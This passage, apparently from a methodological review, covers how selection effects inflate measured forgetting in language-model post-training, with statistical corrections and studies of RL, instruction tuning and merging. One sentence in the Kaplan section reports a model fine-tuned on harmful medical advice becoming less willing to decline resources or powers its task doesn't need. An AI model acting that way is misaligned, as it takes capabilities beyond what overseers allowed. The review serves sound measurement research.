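A model with a constant 33% pass rate would get about 96% of questions right at least once in eight attempts but only 33% right on the last, so about 63% would appear forgotten. The 40.9% reported for GPQA-Diamond is well below that but above the U-shaped baseline. That baseline understates the noise when models score near chance, which is 25% on GPQA-Diamond. Someone who guessed at random on all eight attempts would appear to forget 65% of the questions, more than any model in the study.

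These baselines are too high for greedy decoding because they assume independent answers. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so they often choose the same tokens and repeat the same answer. If all eight checkpoints gave identical answers, nothing would count as forgotten, however uncertain the model was. On GPQA-Diamond, 74.7% of questions were answered correctly by at least one checkpoint, which is what about 3.3 independent attempts would give if every question had a 33.8% pass rate.

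The true baseline for these runs could therefore be anywhere from zero to the figures in the table. Greedy answers can still flip at near ties, so the scores that Li and colleagues report aren't enough to show how much the models forgot. Neither is their finding that up to 32.3% of OlympiadBench questions went from right to wrong between neighbouring checkpoints at some point in a run. With eight independent answers, a question whose pass rate stayed at 50% would go from right to wrong at least once 96% of the time.

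The results on smaller tests are even less certain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a Temporal Forgetting Score of 23.3% on AIME 2024 after GRPO, which is seven problems out of 30.

### Sixty-four answers spread across checkpoints

Li and colleagues have better evidence from repeated sampling. They drew 64 answers per problem from each of the eight checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B, at temperature 0.6. They compared taking all 64 attempts at a problem from the final checkpoint with taking eight from each checkpoint. Spreading the attempts across checkpoints raised the chance of at least one right answer by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 and 4 on AIME 2025.

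The winner's curse does not explain this gain. Every checkpoint gets eight attempts at every problem, whether or not it did well on that problem, so there is no selection. Li and colleagues also prove that their estimate of the chance of success is unbiased. Spreading the attempts across checkpoints would make no difference on average if all eight had the same pass rates, and would make results worse if the final checkpoint had the highest pass rate on every problem. A real gain therefore means that an earlier checkpoint was better than the final one on some problems.

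It is hard to tell how much better. A problem with a 5% pass rate has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and one with a 1% pass rate has a 47% chance. A fall from 5% to 1% therefore roughly halves the measured success over 64 attempts, but lowers the chance of success on a single attempt by only 4 percentage points. The tests are also small, so the 19 points on AIME 2024 are about six problems, and the 4 points on AIME 2025 are about one.

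Majority voting, which picks the most common of the 64 answers, also improved by more than 8 points on AIME 2024. This suggests the differences weren't limited to very rare successes, although mixing checkpoints can also help a vote by making the wrong answers more varied.

### More checkpoints and repeated successes

One way to exclude lucky answers is to require more than one success. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool and tested 100 checkpoints from the run with greedy decoding. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 questions, while 4,553 questions, or 62% more, were each solved by at least three checkpoints.

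Three successes in 100 attempts is a weak requirement. If the attempts were independent, a question with a constant pass rate of 5% would get at least three successes 88% of the time, and the final model would still fail that question 95% of the time. The answers were surely not independent, but without a baseline from an unchanged model, nobody can tell how much of the gap is real.

Bian and colleagues also tried to recover the lost answers by training the selected model to imitate earlier checkpoints on problems where those checkpoints did better. In a Qwen3-4B run with 2,000 questions, the retrained model solved 60 that the selected model had missed and missed 45 that it had solved. At least one earlier checkpoint had solved each of the 60, which they treat as a sign of recovery. With 100 earlier checkpoints, that would be likely even if the answers had changed by chance, and a net gain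 of 15 from 105 changes is only 1.5 standard deviations from zero. The method raised average accuracy on separate search tests by 2.6 to 7.4 points for models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, but as with FlipGuard, such gains are not evidence of earlier forgetting.

A perfect score is also a selected result. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a problem mastered when every answer sampled from the model is right. In a run of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model, 269 of 1,275 later reviews of mastered problems (21%) contained both right and wrong answers. But with eight answers per review, the paper's usual number, a problem whose pass rate stayed at 97% would miss a perfect score 22% of the time.

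They also report that the number of test questions once solved but currently wrong kept climbing after accuracy levelled off. An unchanged model would show the same pattern if its answers varied from one test to the next, because a question answered correctly once counts as "once solved" from then on.

Their controlled experiment is more convincing. Starting from the same checkpoint and the same mastered problems, they either returned the problems to training at once or waited 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the delayed group fell behind in the share of problems with all 16 answers right. Regression to the mean affects both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the difference. The experiment shows that review helps a model keep its scores, but it doesn't measure how far those scores would fall below their true starting level.

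Testing fresh answers at two fixed checkpoints avoids comparing against a maximum. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training a software-engineering agent, retested tasks that had left the training mix before step 350. Between steps 350 and 500, the average reward on these tasks fell by about 0.1 in each of three collections, and the share solved in all four attempts fell from about 87% to 70%. Both scores were measured after the tasks had left training, so even if lucky results led to their removal, that luck can't explain the drop.

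Part of the fall in average reward came from attempts that ended with a formatting error or ran out of space. In one collection, these rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200, and each earned a reward of −1. If all 25 extra failures would otherwise have earned 1, they account for about 0.04 of the 0.10 fall.

### Correcting the maximum

In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) correct the bias directly. They study models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that forget during reinforcement learning even though the set of training problems stays fixed. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, because none scores above the average. As the model changes, so does the set of problems it learns from, and it can drift away from solutions that training no longer reinforces.

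They define two quantities, each averaged over the test questions:

- Attained gain is the best pass rate reached so far minus the starting pass rate.
- Unrecovered loss is the best pass rate reached so far minus the current one.

Attained gain minus unrecovered loss equals the change in average accuracy. For example, training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics produced an attained gain of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5, so average accuracy rose by 10.7 points. Unrecovered loss equals the Temporal Forgetting Score if each checkpoint gives a single right or wrong answer to each question and the starting model counts as a checkpoint.

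Attained gain and unrecovered loss both use the best pass rate, which researchers must estimate from a limited number of answers. Shen and colleagues prove that the highest estimate is too high on average. It is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best checkpoint, so its average is at least the true best pass rate, and higher whenever chance can give another checkpoint the highest estimate. The proof holds even if the estimates are correlated. The error adds the same amount to attained gain and unrecovered loss, so it cancels in the change in accuracy and can't be detected from an average score.

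Their remedy is cross-fitting, which uses separate answers to choose the best checkpoint and to score it:

1. Draw 160 answers to each question from every checkpoint and split them at random into two halves of 80.
2. Find the checkpoint with the highest score in the first half, and take its score from the second half.
3. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two scores.
4. Do this for 100 random splits and average the results.

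A lucky score on the first half can still decide which checkpoint is selected as the best, but the luck doesn't carry over to the second half, so an unchanged model has an estimated loss of zero on average. Shen and colleagues keep negative estimates because replacing them with zero would bring back an upward bias.

The next table shows the expected results for one question and three checkpoints, with 160 answers from each.

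| True pass rates in order | True loss | Loss from the highest score | Cross-fitted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 3.3 points | 0 |
| 50%, 60%, 50% | 10 points | 10.1 points | 8.3 points |

In the second row, cross-fitting uses 80 answers and picks the 60% checkpoint about five times out of six. The rest of the time, it picks a 50% checkpoint and correctly estimates its pass rate as 50%, which is below the best checkpoint's 60%. Because no checkpoint has a higher true pass rate than the best one, picking the wrong checkpoint can't raise the estimate on average. The estimated loss is therefore conservative, meaning that on average it never exceeds the true loss and is often smaller.

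The shortfall is usually modest, but its size depends on the problem, as *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) warns for this type of estimator. For ten checkpoints and halves of 80, a bound proved by Viakhirev and colleagues puts the worst case at about 12 points on a single question.

Shen and colleagues say they estimate both quantities by cross-fitting, but when reporting results they name the method only for the training problems. On 500 mathematics training problems, the cross-fitted loss kept growing during ordinary reinforcement learning, but it stayed small on the coding problems. They don't say which estimator they used for their main tables, which cover problems held out of training.

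If those tables use the uncorrected maximum of 160 answers, noise could contribute a few points. With ten checkpoints and pass rates that follow the U-shaped curve, an unchanged model would appear to lose 3 to 4 points at the tables' mathematics and coding accuracies. Real changes in the pass rates would make the bias smaller, because fewer checkpoints would have a realistic chance of scoring highest.

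### The same training data in two orders

To test whether the order of learning causes forgetting, Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers that models produced during reinforcement learning, then trained fresh copies of the starting models to imitate them. One copy saw the answers in their original order and the other in a random order, with everything else the same. The problems were competition mathematics, short programming tasks, and logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie.

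Pass@64 in the table is the chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts.

| Problems and model | Unrecovered loss, original order | Unrecovered loss, shuffled | Pass@64, original order | Pass@64, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 | 7.2 | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 | 3.6 | 51.9% | 59.4% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 7.3 | 4.4 | 46.8% | 52.1% |
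| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7 | 2.9 | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 12.4 | 4.3 | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 7.3 | 2.8 | 77.6% | 79.3% |

The original order produced more unrecovered loss than shuffling did in all six cases. Any bias from taking the maximum would affect both columns, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the individual values. Noise could explain most of the losses of about 3 to 4 points after shuffling, but it is unlikely to explain the 8.1-point gap between the two Llama coding models.

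The original order also produced larger attained gains in every case. Pass rates that swing up and down during training would produce that combination, and so would noisier estimates. Pass@64 helps to tell these explanations apart because it is measured only on the final models, with no maximum over checkpoints. It was 5 to 8 points lower with the original order in three of the six cases and nearly equal in the other three.

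The shuffled models had higher ordinary accuracy in four cases, by 0.8 to 3.8 points, and lower accuracy in two, by 1.2 and 3.1 points. Forgetting was therefore real enough to matter in some of these runs, but models with a lower unrecovered loss weren't always more accurate.

### Replaying old successes

A developer can't shuffle answers that the model hasn't produced yet, so Shen and colleagues tested replay during reinforcement learning. Their method stores the model's correct answers and keeps training it on a sample of them, favouring problems that have recently been hard for it.

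| Problems and model | Unrecovered loss, standard | Unrecovered loss, replay | Pass@64, starting model | Pass@64, standard | Pass@64, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 2.4 | 76.4% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 22.4% | 31.8% | 59.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 3.4 | 63.6% | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 7.7 | 1.7 | 60.2% | 42.7% | 57.8% |
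| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.5 | 4.5 | 77.3% | 68.8% | 75.5% |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 7.9 | 4.1 | 84.8% | 70.3% | 83.7% |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.3 | 3.2 | 85.8% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 9.1 | 6.6 | 80.8% | 69.8% | 77.9% |

Noise alone can't explain the largest losses under standard training. If the table used uncorrected maximums over as many as 50 checkpoints and every question had the same pass rate, which is the noisiest case, the bias would be about 7.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics and 8.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The reported losses are larger, at 9.6 and 17.5 points. Under the more realistic U-shaped curve with ten checkpoints, noise would account for about a third of the first loss and a fifth of the second.

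The drops in pass@64 are separate evidence of real damage. On mathematics and coding, standard training raised single-attempt accuracy by 7 to 37 points but lowered pass@64 by 6 to 17 points. A question's pass@64 falls only when its pass rate does, and averaging over the whole test involves no selection. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the 9.6-point drop is equivalent to losing the ability to solve about 58 of the 600 test problems.

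Most of this lost coverage is probably on questions that the starting model solved only occasionally. Such losses can still matter for further training, because reinforcement learning can't reinforce a solution the model never produces. The letter-arithmetic puzzles, in which each letter stands for a digit, are an extreme example. The starting model succeeded on only 0.4% of attempts but solved 22.4% of puzzles within 64 tries. Standard training stalled at 31.8% accuracy, while replay reached 58.6%. After standard training, pass@64 was no higher than accuracy, so the final model solved a puzzle either nearly always or almost never.

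Unrecovered loss barely reflects this failure. It was only 0.2 points under standard training, because losing a solution with a pass rate of 1% lowers the score on that question by at most one point.

Replay lowered unrecovered loss in seven of the eight cases, but on mathematics and coding it also lowered attained gain. For Llama on mathematics, the loss fell by 6.0 points and the gain by 5.8, so accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Steadier pass rates would lower both the loss and the gain without making single answers better. But pass@64 rose by 15.1 points, so replay did preserve many rare solutions. For Qwen3-8B-Base, replay also raised accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%.

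### Swings in individual pass rates

Shen and colleagues also measure how much each question's pass rate swings during training by adding up the size of each change between neighbouring checkpoints. If the true pass rate only rises or only falls, the total can't exceed 1, so they interpret larger totals as cycles of learning and forgetting.

Noise inflates this measure too, because random changes in either direction add to the total, and they describe no correction for it. With 160 answers per checkpoint, a question whose true pass rate stays at 50% would appear to move by about 4.5 points between checkpoints, so its total would pass 1 after about 23 intervals. Replay and shuffling both reduced the number of questions with very large totals. Noise affects every run, so comparing runs with and without these methods is more informative than the totals themselves. But a method that pushes pass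 rates towards 0 or 1 would also reduce the noise, and so lower the totals.

The share of questions that improved without ever declining does allow for chance, because it relies on a statistical test of each change between neighbouring checkpoints. Replay raised this share from 6.5% to 24.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics. But each test has up to a 2.5% chance of showing a false decline, and a single false decline disqualifies a question. Over 20 intervals, chance alone could disqualify up to about 40% of the questions that never got worse.

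## Losses in average scores over whole test sets

The selection artifact can't explain a fall in a model's average score over a whole test, because the average also includes the questions that improved by luck. If the average falls by more than sampling error can explain, the loss is real, even if each version of the model answered each question only once.

### Why selection does not affect the average

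The expected difference between a question's new and old scores is the change in its pass rate. The average of these expected differences over the whole test set is the change in the mean pass rate. Lucky and unlucky answers make the measured change less precise, but they don't bias it.

This holds only if researchers choose the questions without looking at the answers being compared. If they drop every question the old model got wrong, a model with 75% accuracy scores 100% on the rest. On a second run, the same unchanged model would score only about 88% if its pass rates follow Wang's U-shaped curve. Filtering by the old model's results does not bias the comparison if researchers then collect new answers from both versions on the remaining questions.

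### Paired standard errors

A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary by chance. When both versions answer the same questions, the calculation should use the difference between their scores on each question. Miller gives the formula as the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of questions.

Here is an example with 400 questions and one answer per question from each version.

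| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 250 | 50 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 70 |

Accuracy on the 400 questions falls from 75% to 70%. The score changes by −1 on 50 questions, +1 on 30 and 0 on the rest, so the mean change is −0.05. The variance is the mean of the squared changes minus the square of the mean change, or 80/400 − 0.05² = 0.1975. The standard error is √(0.1975/400) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean, from −9.4 to −0.6 points. The model probably did get worse on average, though perhaps only slightly.

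Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of questions would give a standard error of 3.2 points and an interval from −11.2 to +1.2, which includes zero. Pairing reduces the standard error because the same questions tend to be hard for both versions, and subtracting one version's score from the other's on each question removes that shared variation.

Many papers report two scores and no standard error. Wang found that across many pairs of models, the paired standard error is close to √(m(1 − m)/N), where m is the accuracy of one model and N is the number of questions. For the example above, this rule also gives 2.2 points. Small tests can detect only large changes. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, with one answer per problem, two typical models with about 50% accuracy must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant. Averaging many answers to each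 problem reduces this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

The formula needs an adjustment when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error of a score on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### The alignment tax

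Researchers measured losses in average scores well before they began counting flips in language models. The InstructGPT results that introduced the alignment tax were losses of this kind. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) tracked the tax as they trained a small open model, OpenLLaMA-3B. They first instruction-tuned the model. Then they repeatedly had it write several responses to each prompt and trained it on the response that a reward model scored highest.

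As the reward rose, scores on French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Across the plotted training methods and amounts of training, translation scores range from roughly 5 to 30 on the 100-point BLEU scale, reading scores range from roughly 11 to 18 out of 100, and common-sense accuracy stays between about 54% and 55%. The translation losses are far too large to be due to chance. The small fall in common-sense accuracy is weaker evidence of a real loss, especially if measured from the peak, because the peak is selected for being the highest score.

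Lin and colleagues reduced the alignment tax by averaging the model's weights from before and after alignment. They also tested Zephyr-7B-β, a model built on Mistral 7B, with a version of the method that mixes the two sets of weights in different proportions in different layers. Reading comprehension scores rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation scores from 36.6 to 37.2. The averaged model also won 9.3% of comparisons against GPT-4's responses, up from 8.1%.

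### Losses across many skills

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured a much wider range of behavior. The researchers trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical material. Each trained version received further instruction tuning, DPO or both. The tests drew about 19,300 samples from 28 benchmarks and produced 52 measures of knowledge, default behavior and the ability to follow procedures. The models answered at temperature zero, and the results are averages of three runs.

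Average losses were 12.7% after instruction tuning, but only 2.4% to 2.7% after DPO. The gap remained when both methods used the same amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. These figures are percentages of the original model's scores, so a fall from 50 to 45 points counts as 10%.

The average conceals large differences between model families. The next table shows changes after instruction tuning on legal material.

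| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of responses | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Shorter answers with fewer bullet points aren't necessarily worse, and Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes are trade-offs. The 12.7% therefore measures how much behavior drifted, not how much ability the models lost. Other results are harder to explain as trade-offs. Scores on multilingual tests fell by up to 29.4% for Llama, and the ability to keep track of a conversation over several turns fell by 16.6%. Combined scores for factual knowledge, mathematics and programming fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, while Qwen's stayed stable. DPO after instruction tuning reversed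 much of the damage in some areas, reducing Llama's loss in following instructions from 13.5% to 1.7%.

Repeating a test at temperature zero mostly repeats the same answers, so three runs do little to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The samples average about 690 per benchmark. By Wang's rule, a model that scores 50% on 690 questions has a standard error of 1.9 points, which is 3.8% of its score. A change of less than about 7.5% of the score on one such benchmark could easily be due to chance. Averages over several benchmarks and models are more precise, and the overall gap between instruction tuning and DPO is unlikely to be noise.

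Thede and colleagues also tried merging each tuned model with its original, which reduced the losses but gave up some of the gains on legal tasks. Lin and colleagues had found that a small share of the aligned weights could reduce the alignment tax without hurting alignment, so merging may give up more of the gains when the aim is to teach a specialty.

### A judgment that post-training changed

A fall in the average can also reflect a change in how a model uses information it still has. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Each model had to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI, using 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

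Laubrock read the probabilities that each model gave to the answers "human" and "AI" instead of sampling an answer. This removes the randomness of sampled answers and leaves only the uncertainty from the choice of texts and models. The outcome, d′, measures how well those probabilities separate human texts from AI texts. It is zero at chance and negative if a model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

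With identical prompts before and after post-training, d′ fell by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). A fall of that size would take a model that starts at chance from ranking 50% of random pairs of texts correctly to about 40%. All six model families declined on average, two of them only slightly. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average fall was 0.29.

The models still held much of the relevant information. Simple classifiers trained on their internal activations could separate the texts well, and a classifier trained on the base model's activations for the text itself usually worked on the post-trained model too. Some post-trained models represented the distinction less clearly at the point where the model forms its answer. Users might see little of the retained information, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

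Post-training can also improve this kind of judgment. Several base models were poor at telling whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, although their activations contained the answer, and post-training largely fixed this.

### Training on another model's outputs

Instruction tuning often uses answers written by a different model, which can lower scores on unrelated tests. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests, then tested each on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Most kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and olympiad problems, which require long reasoning. With 200 problems per benchmark, a drop of less than about 7 points could be chance, but the differences between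 models were large.

Qwen models lost ability even when they trained on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models, so imitation of a weaker teacher doesn't explain the loss. General damage to the weights doesn't fit either, because when the researchers trained a model on its own answers under one label and another model's answers under a second label, its reasoning suffered only under the second label.

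They tentatively conclude that the training pushes a model into a style of reasoning that it uses badly. Briefly training the student on chat replies it had written before the damage usually restored most of its performance, even though those replies were unrelated to the mathematics tests. Starting the student's answer with text from its original version also helped. Training on lists of numbers from another model, which shouldn't affect reasoning style, did much less harm.

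Regression to the mean doesn't explain the recovery, because the researchers tested whole samples of problems, not just the failed ones. The initial drop in scores was real, but much of the ability remained. Some of it may have been lost, because one damaged Qwen model did not quite match the original even with 64 attempts per problem.

### Choosing the worst of many results

Selection also affects average scores when researchers calculate many averages and report only the worst. Suppose an unchanged model takes 28 independent tests twice, and each change in score has a standard error of 1.9 points. The worst change will be a fall of about 3.8 points on average, so a report of that test alone would suggest a loss even though the model is the same. There is about a 50% chance that at least one fall will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

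The winner's curse inflates real losses too. *CapTrack* combines 52 measures, seven models, two subjects and three training sequences, which gives more than 2,000 results to choose from. Its most striking example is an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data. Factual accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.4%, while multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. A stable score on one test therefore doesn't rule out losses elsewhere, but the 16.4% loss would probably be somewhat smaller on new questions.

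Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested for this shrinkage. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice, measured seven aspects of its behavior, and then wrote new questions about the two that shifted most clearly. One of these was whether the model declines resources or powers that its task doesn't require. The model's score on this fell by about 18 points on the original questions and by 12 on the new ones, with a 95% interval from 8 to 17. The loss was real, although the first estimate was probably too high. That estimate was also imprecise, with an interval from about 7 to 30 points, so the difference alone doesn't prove that selection inflated it.

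In the same study, Kaplan compared two sets of answers from each of 40 unchanged model setups. Two of the 40 intervals for the difference excluded zero, as expected from a 5% error rate. Someone who reported only those two would have wrongly concluded that the models had drifted.

When a recipe is run with several random seeds, the run with the worst score may really have produced a worse model, but its measured loss is still likely to be exaggerated. The average over all the runs describes the recipe better. The same caution applies to the worst of several checkpoints.

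### The Holm correction

The Holm correction limits the risk of false findings when researchers test several results. It uses p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. For m comparisons and a 5% error rate, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
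3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before it count as significant.

The chance of even one false finding is then at most 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent.

Laubrock applied this correction to 18 comparisons, one for each of the six model families on each of the three sets of texts. In 14 of them, d′ fell after post-training, and six of those falls survived the correction. Five were on the textbook summaries, ranging from 0.32 for OLMo 2 to 0.95 for Gemma 3 12B. The sixth was 0.65, for Qwen3 on the newspaper segments. The seventh-smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, and three falls of 0.45 to 0.51 on the chat messages narrowly missed this threshold. The chat results were also less precise, so those falls could still be real.

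The correction is reliable only if it counts every comparison that was made. Laubrock acknowledges choosing the group of 18 after the fact, and repeated the calculation with all 75 contrasts that were tested. The smallest p-value then had to be below 0.0007, and five of the six falls remained significant. But three of the six disappeared or reversed when the prompt was worded differently, and no correction for multiple tests can detect that problem.

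The correction doesn't adjust the estimated size of an effect either, so the winner's curse still applies and the 0.95 for Gemma is probably too high. The average fall of 0.34 doesn't have this bias because it includes all 18 comparisons.

### What an average can hide

People often object that averages hide real losses by offsetting them with gains, and Xu and Wu's comparisons of commercial models showed that this can happen. An overall score can also dilute damage in one area. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the score across all seven aspects of behavior did not change. If one of seven equally weighted parts falls by 18 points and the others stay the same, the overall score falls by only 2.6 points.

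Even so, an average puts limits on the gross loss, which is the sum of the falls in pass rate on all questions that got worse, divided by the total number of questions in the test. In the 400-question example, the average fell by 5 points. If we ignore sampling error, the gross loss must be at least 5 points, because gains can only offset losses. At least 5% of the questions must have got worse, because no pass rate can fall by more than 100 points. The gross loss also can't exceed 30 points, the share of questions that the new model gets wrong.

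Results on individual questions set an upper limit on the gross loss. When a question's pass rate falls from p to q, the fall p − q is never more than p(1 − q), the chance of a negative flip. The gross loss is therefore no larger than the expected negative flip rate, estimated at 12.5% from the 50 negative flips in 400 questions. This puts the gross loss in this example between 5 and 12.5 points, apart from sampling error.

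The lower limit is informative when losses greatly exceed gains, as they did for OpenMath2, but it is zero when gains match or exceed losses.

An average also doesn't show which questions got worse, and it can rise while a model loses rare solutions, as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. Researchers can recover some detail by dividing a test into subjects before they see the results and reporting the average for every subject. These averages are free of selection but less precise. With 100 questions instead of 400, the standard error doubles.

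## How to correct for selection and how many answers to collect

The selection artifact doesn't affect an average over a whole test set, but developers often need to know which questions got worse and by how much. To find out, they must either collect new answers or adjust the results they already have. Collecting new answers is usually better, because every adjustment depends on assumptions about how pass rates vary.

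### Fresh answers from both versions

The most direct correction has three steps:

1. Flag questions using the existing answers, and fix the list.
2. Have both versions answer every question on the list again.
3. Subtract the new version's score from the old version's, using only the fresh answers.

The result estimates the average fall in pass rate on that list. In the earlier 1,000-question example with 30 damaged questions, the list had 114 entries and a true average fall of 21 points. One fresh answer per question from each version would estimate that fall with a standard error of about 5 points, and ten would reduce it to 1.6.

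Correcting for selection requires fresh answers from both versions. The list of flagged questions favours those on which the old version was lucky or the new one was unlucky. Rerunning only the new version removes its bad luck from the comparison but leaves in the old version's good luck, because the old version's recorded answers to these questions are all correct.

| Answers used for the 114 flagged questions | Old version | New version | Apparent loss |
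|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Fresh answers from the new version only | 100% | 39% | 61 points |
| Fresh answers from the old version only | 60% | 0% | 60 points |
| Fresh answers from both | 60% | 39% | 21 points |

The original record overstates the loss by 79 points, and rerunning only the new version still overstates it by 40. That is about half the original error, but the share can vary with the model's accuracy. If pass rates follow Wang's U-shaped curve, an unchanged model with accuracy m scores (1 + m)/3 on its flagged questions. Rerunning only the new version would then show a false loss of (2 − m)/3, which is 60 points at 20% accuracy, 50 at 50% and 40 at 80%.

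### Splitting the answers already collected

Researchers who already have several answers per question can use some of them to flag questions and the rest to measure the loss, which is called sample splitting. Cross-fitting, which Shen and colleagues used to score the best checkpoint, also swaps the roles of the two sets and averages the results.

If each version answers every question twice, the first pair of answers (one from each version) would produce a list of about 114 questions in the example, and the second pair would measure the loss on them. When the pairs swap roles, the second would produce its own list of about 114. Only about 39 questions would appear on both lists, and 24 of those would be real losses. Counting only questions that flip in both pairs therefore cuts the false share from 76% to about 37%.

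The split has to divide the answers to each question, because a result on one question can't show whether the model got worse at another. Machine-learning researchers more often set aside some of the questions, which shows how well a model does on questions nobody used for tuning.

If researchers split ten answers into two sets of five, they estimate the average loss on a list chosen with five answers rather than all ten. The five-answer list will usually contain more false entries.

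Splitting the data cannot remove an error that affects both halves. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a programme that assigns refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment rule could raise employment above random assignment. A standard evaluation, which used a predictive model to fill in unobserved outcomes, still reported gains of around 60%. The paper also proves that such false gains can survive sample splitting when the predictions have systematic errors.

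The proportion of right answers is an unbiased estimate of a pass rate, so language-model tests usually don't have this problem. It returns when the grader can't read the new version's answers, as in Han and Kim's experiment with a tight length limit.

### Shrinking one flagged result

Empirical-Bayes shrinkage needs no second set of answers. It pulls each extreme result towards what is typical for the test, and the data determine how strongly. For right-or-wrong answers, the usual choice is a beta-binomial model. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b describes how pass rates vary across questions, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of x right answers out of n at any particular pass rate. The estimated pass rate is then

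(x + a)/(n + a + b),

as if the model had given a extra right answers and b extra wrong ones.

Suppose each version answers a question once, and the old version gets it right while the new version gets it wrong. If both versions have 80% accuracy overall and their pass rates follow the U-shaped curve, then a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The old version's estimated pass rate is (1 + 0.8)/(1 + 1) = 90%, and the new version's is (0 + 0.8)/(1 + 1) = 40%. Shrinkage reduces the apparent loss from 100 percentage points to 50.

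That is still far too much if the update changed little. An unchanged model has a true loss of zero, and its pass rate on such questions averages 60%. Treating the versions separately ignores that a question one version fails is more likely to be hard for the other too.

A better calculation uses both answers together. Suppose the update left the pass rates of 90% of questions unchanged and gave the other 10% new pass rates, drawn from the same curve and unrelated to the old ones.

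1. An unchanged question produces a right answer and then a wrong one with probability 0.8 × 0.2/2 = 0.08.
2. A changed question does so with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
3. The probability that this flagged question changed is therefore (0.1 × 0.16)/(0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.08) = 18%.
4. A changed question with this record has an expected loss of 50 points, and an unchanged one has none, so the estimate is 0.18 × 50 = 9 points.

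The next table applies the same steps to questions with more answers.

| Right answers, old and new | Observed loss | Loss after shrinking separately | Probability of a real change | Loss after shrinking jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1, 0 of 1 | 100 points | 50 points | 18% | 9 points |
| 3 of 4, 1 of 4 | 50 points | 40 points | 9% | 4 points |
| 4 of 4, 0 of 4 | 100 points | 80 points | 89% | 71 points |

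Four right answers before the update followed by four wrong ones after it are convincing evidence of a real change, but a fall from three right answers to one is not. Under this model, a real change usually takes a question's success rate close to 0% or 100%, so mixed results both before and after the update suggest that the question was always uncertain. If the update instead made many small changes, the estimate for the middle row would be different, so researchers should check how much the results depend on the assumed kind of change.

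One answer per question isn't enough to estimate a and b either. It shows the average pass rate but not how much pass rates vary between questions. A model that has an 80% chance of solving each question would get about the same results as one that always solves 80% of the questions and never solves the rest. Estimating a and b requires two or more answers from each version on at least some questions.

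### Bootstrap correction

The bootstrap estimates the selection bias by repeating the selection on artificial data:

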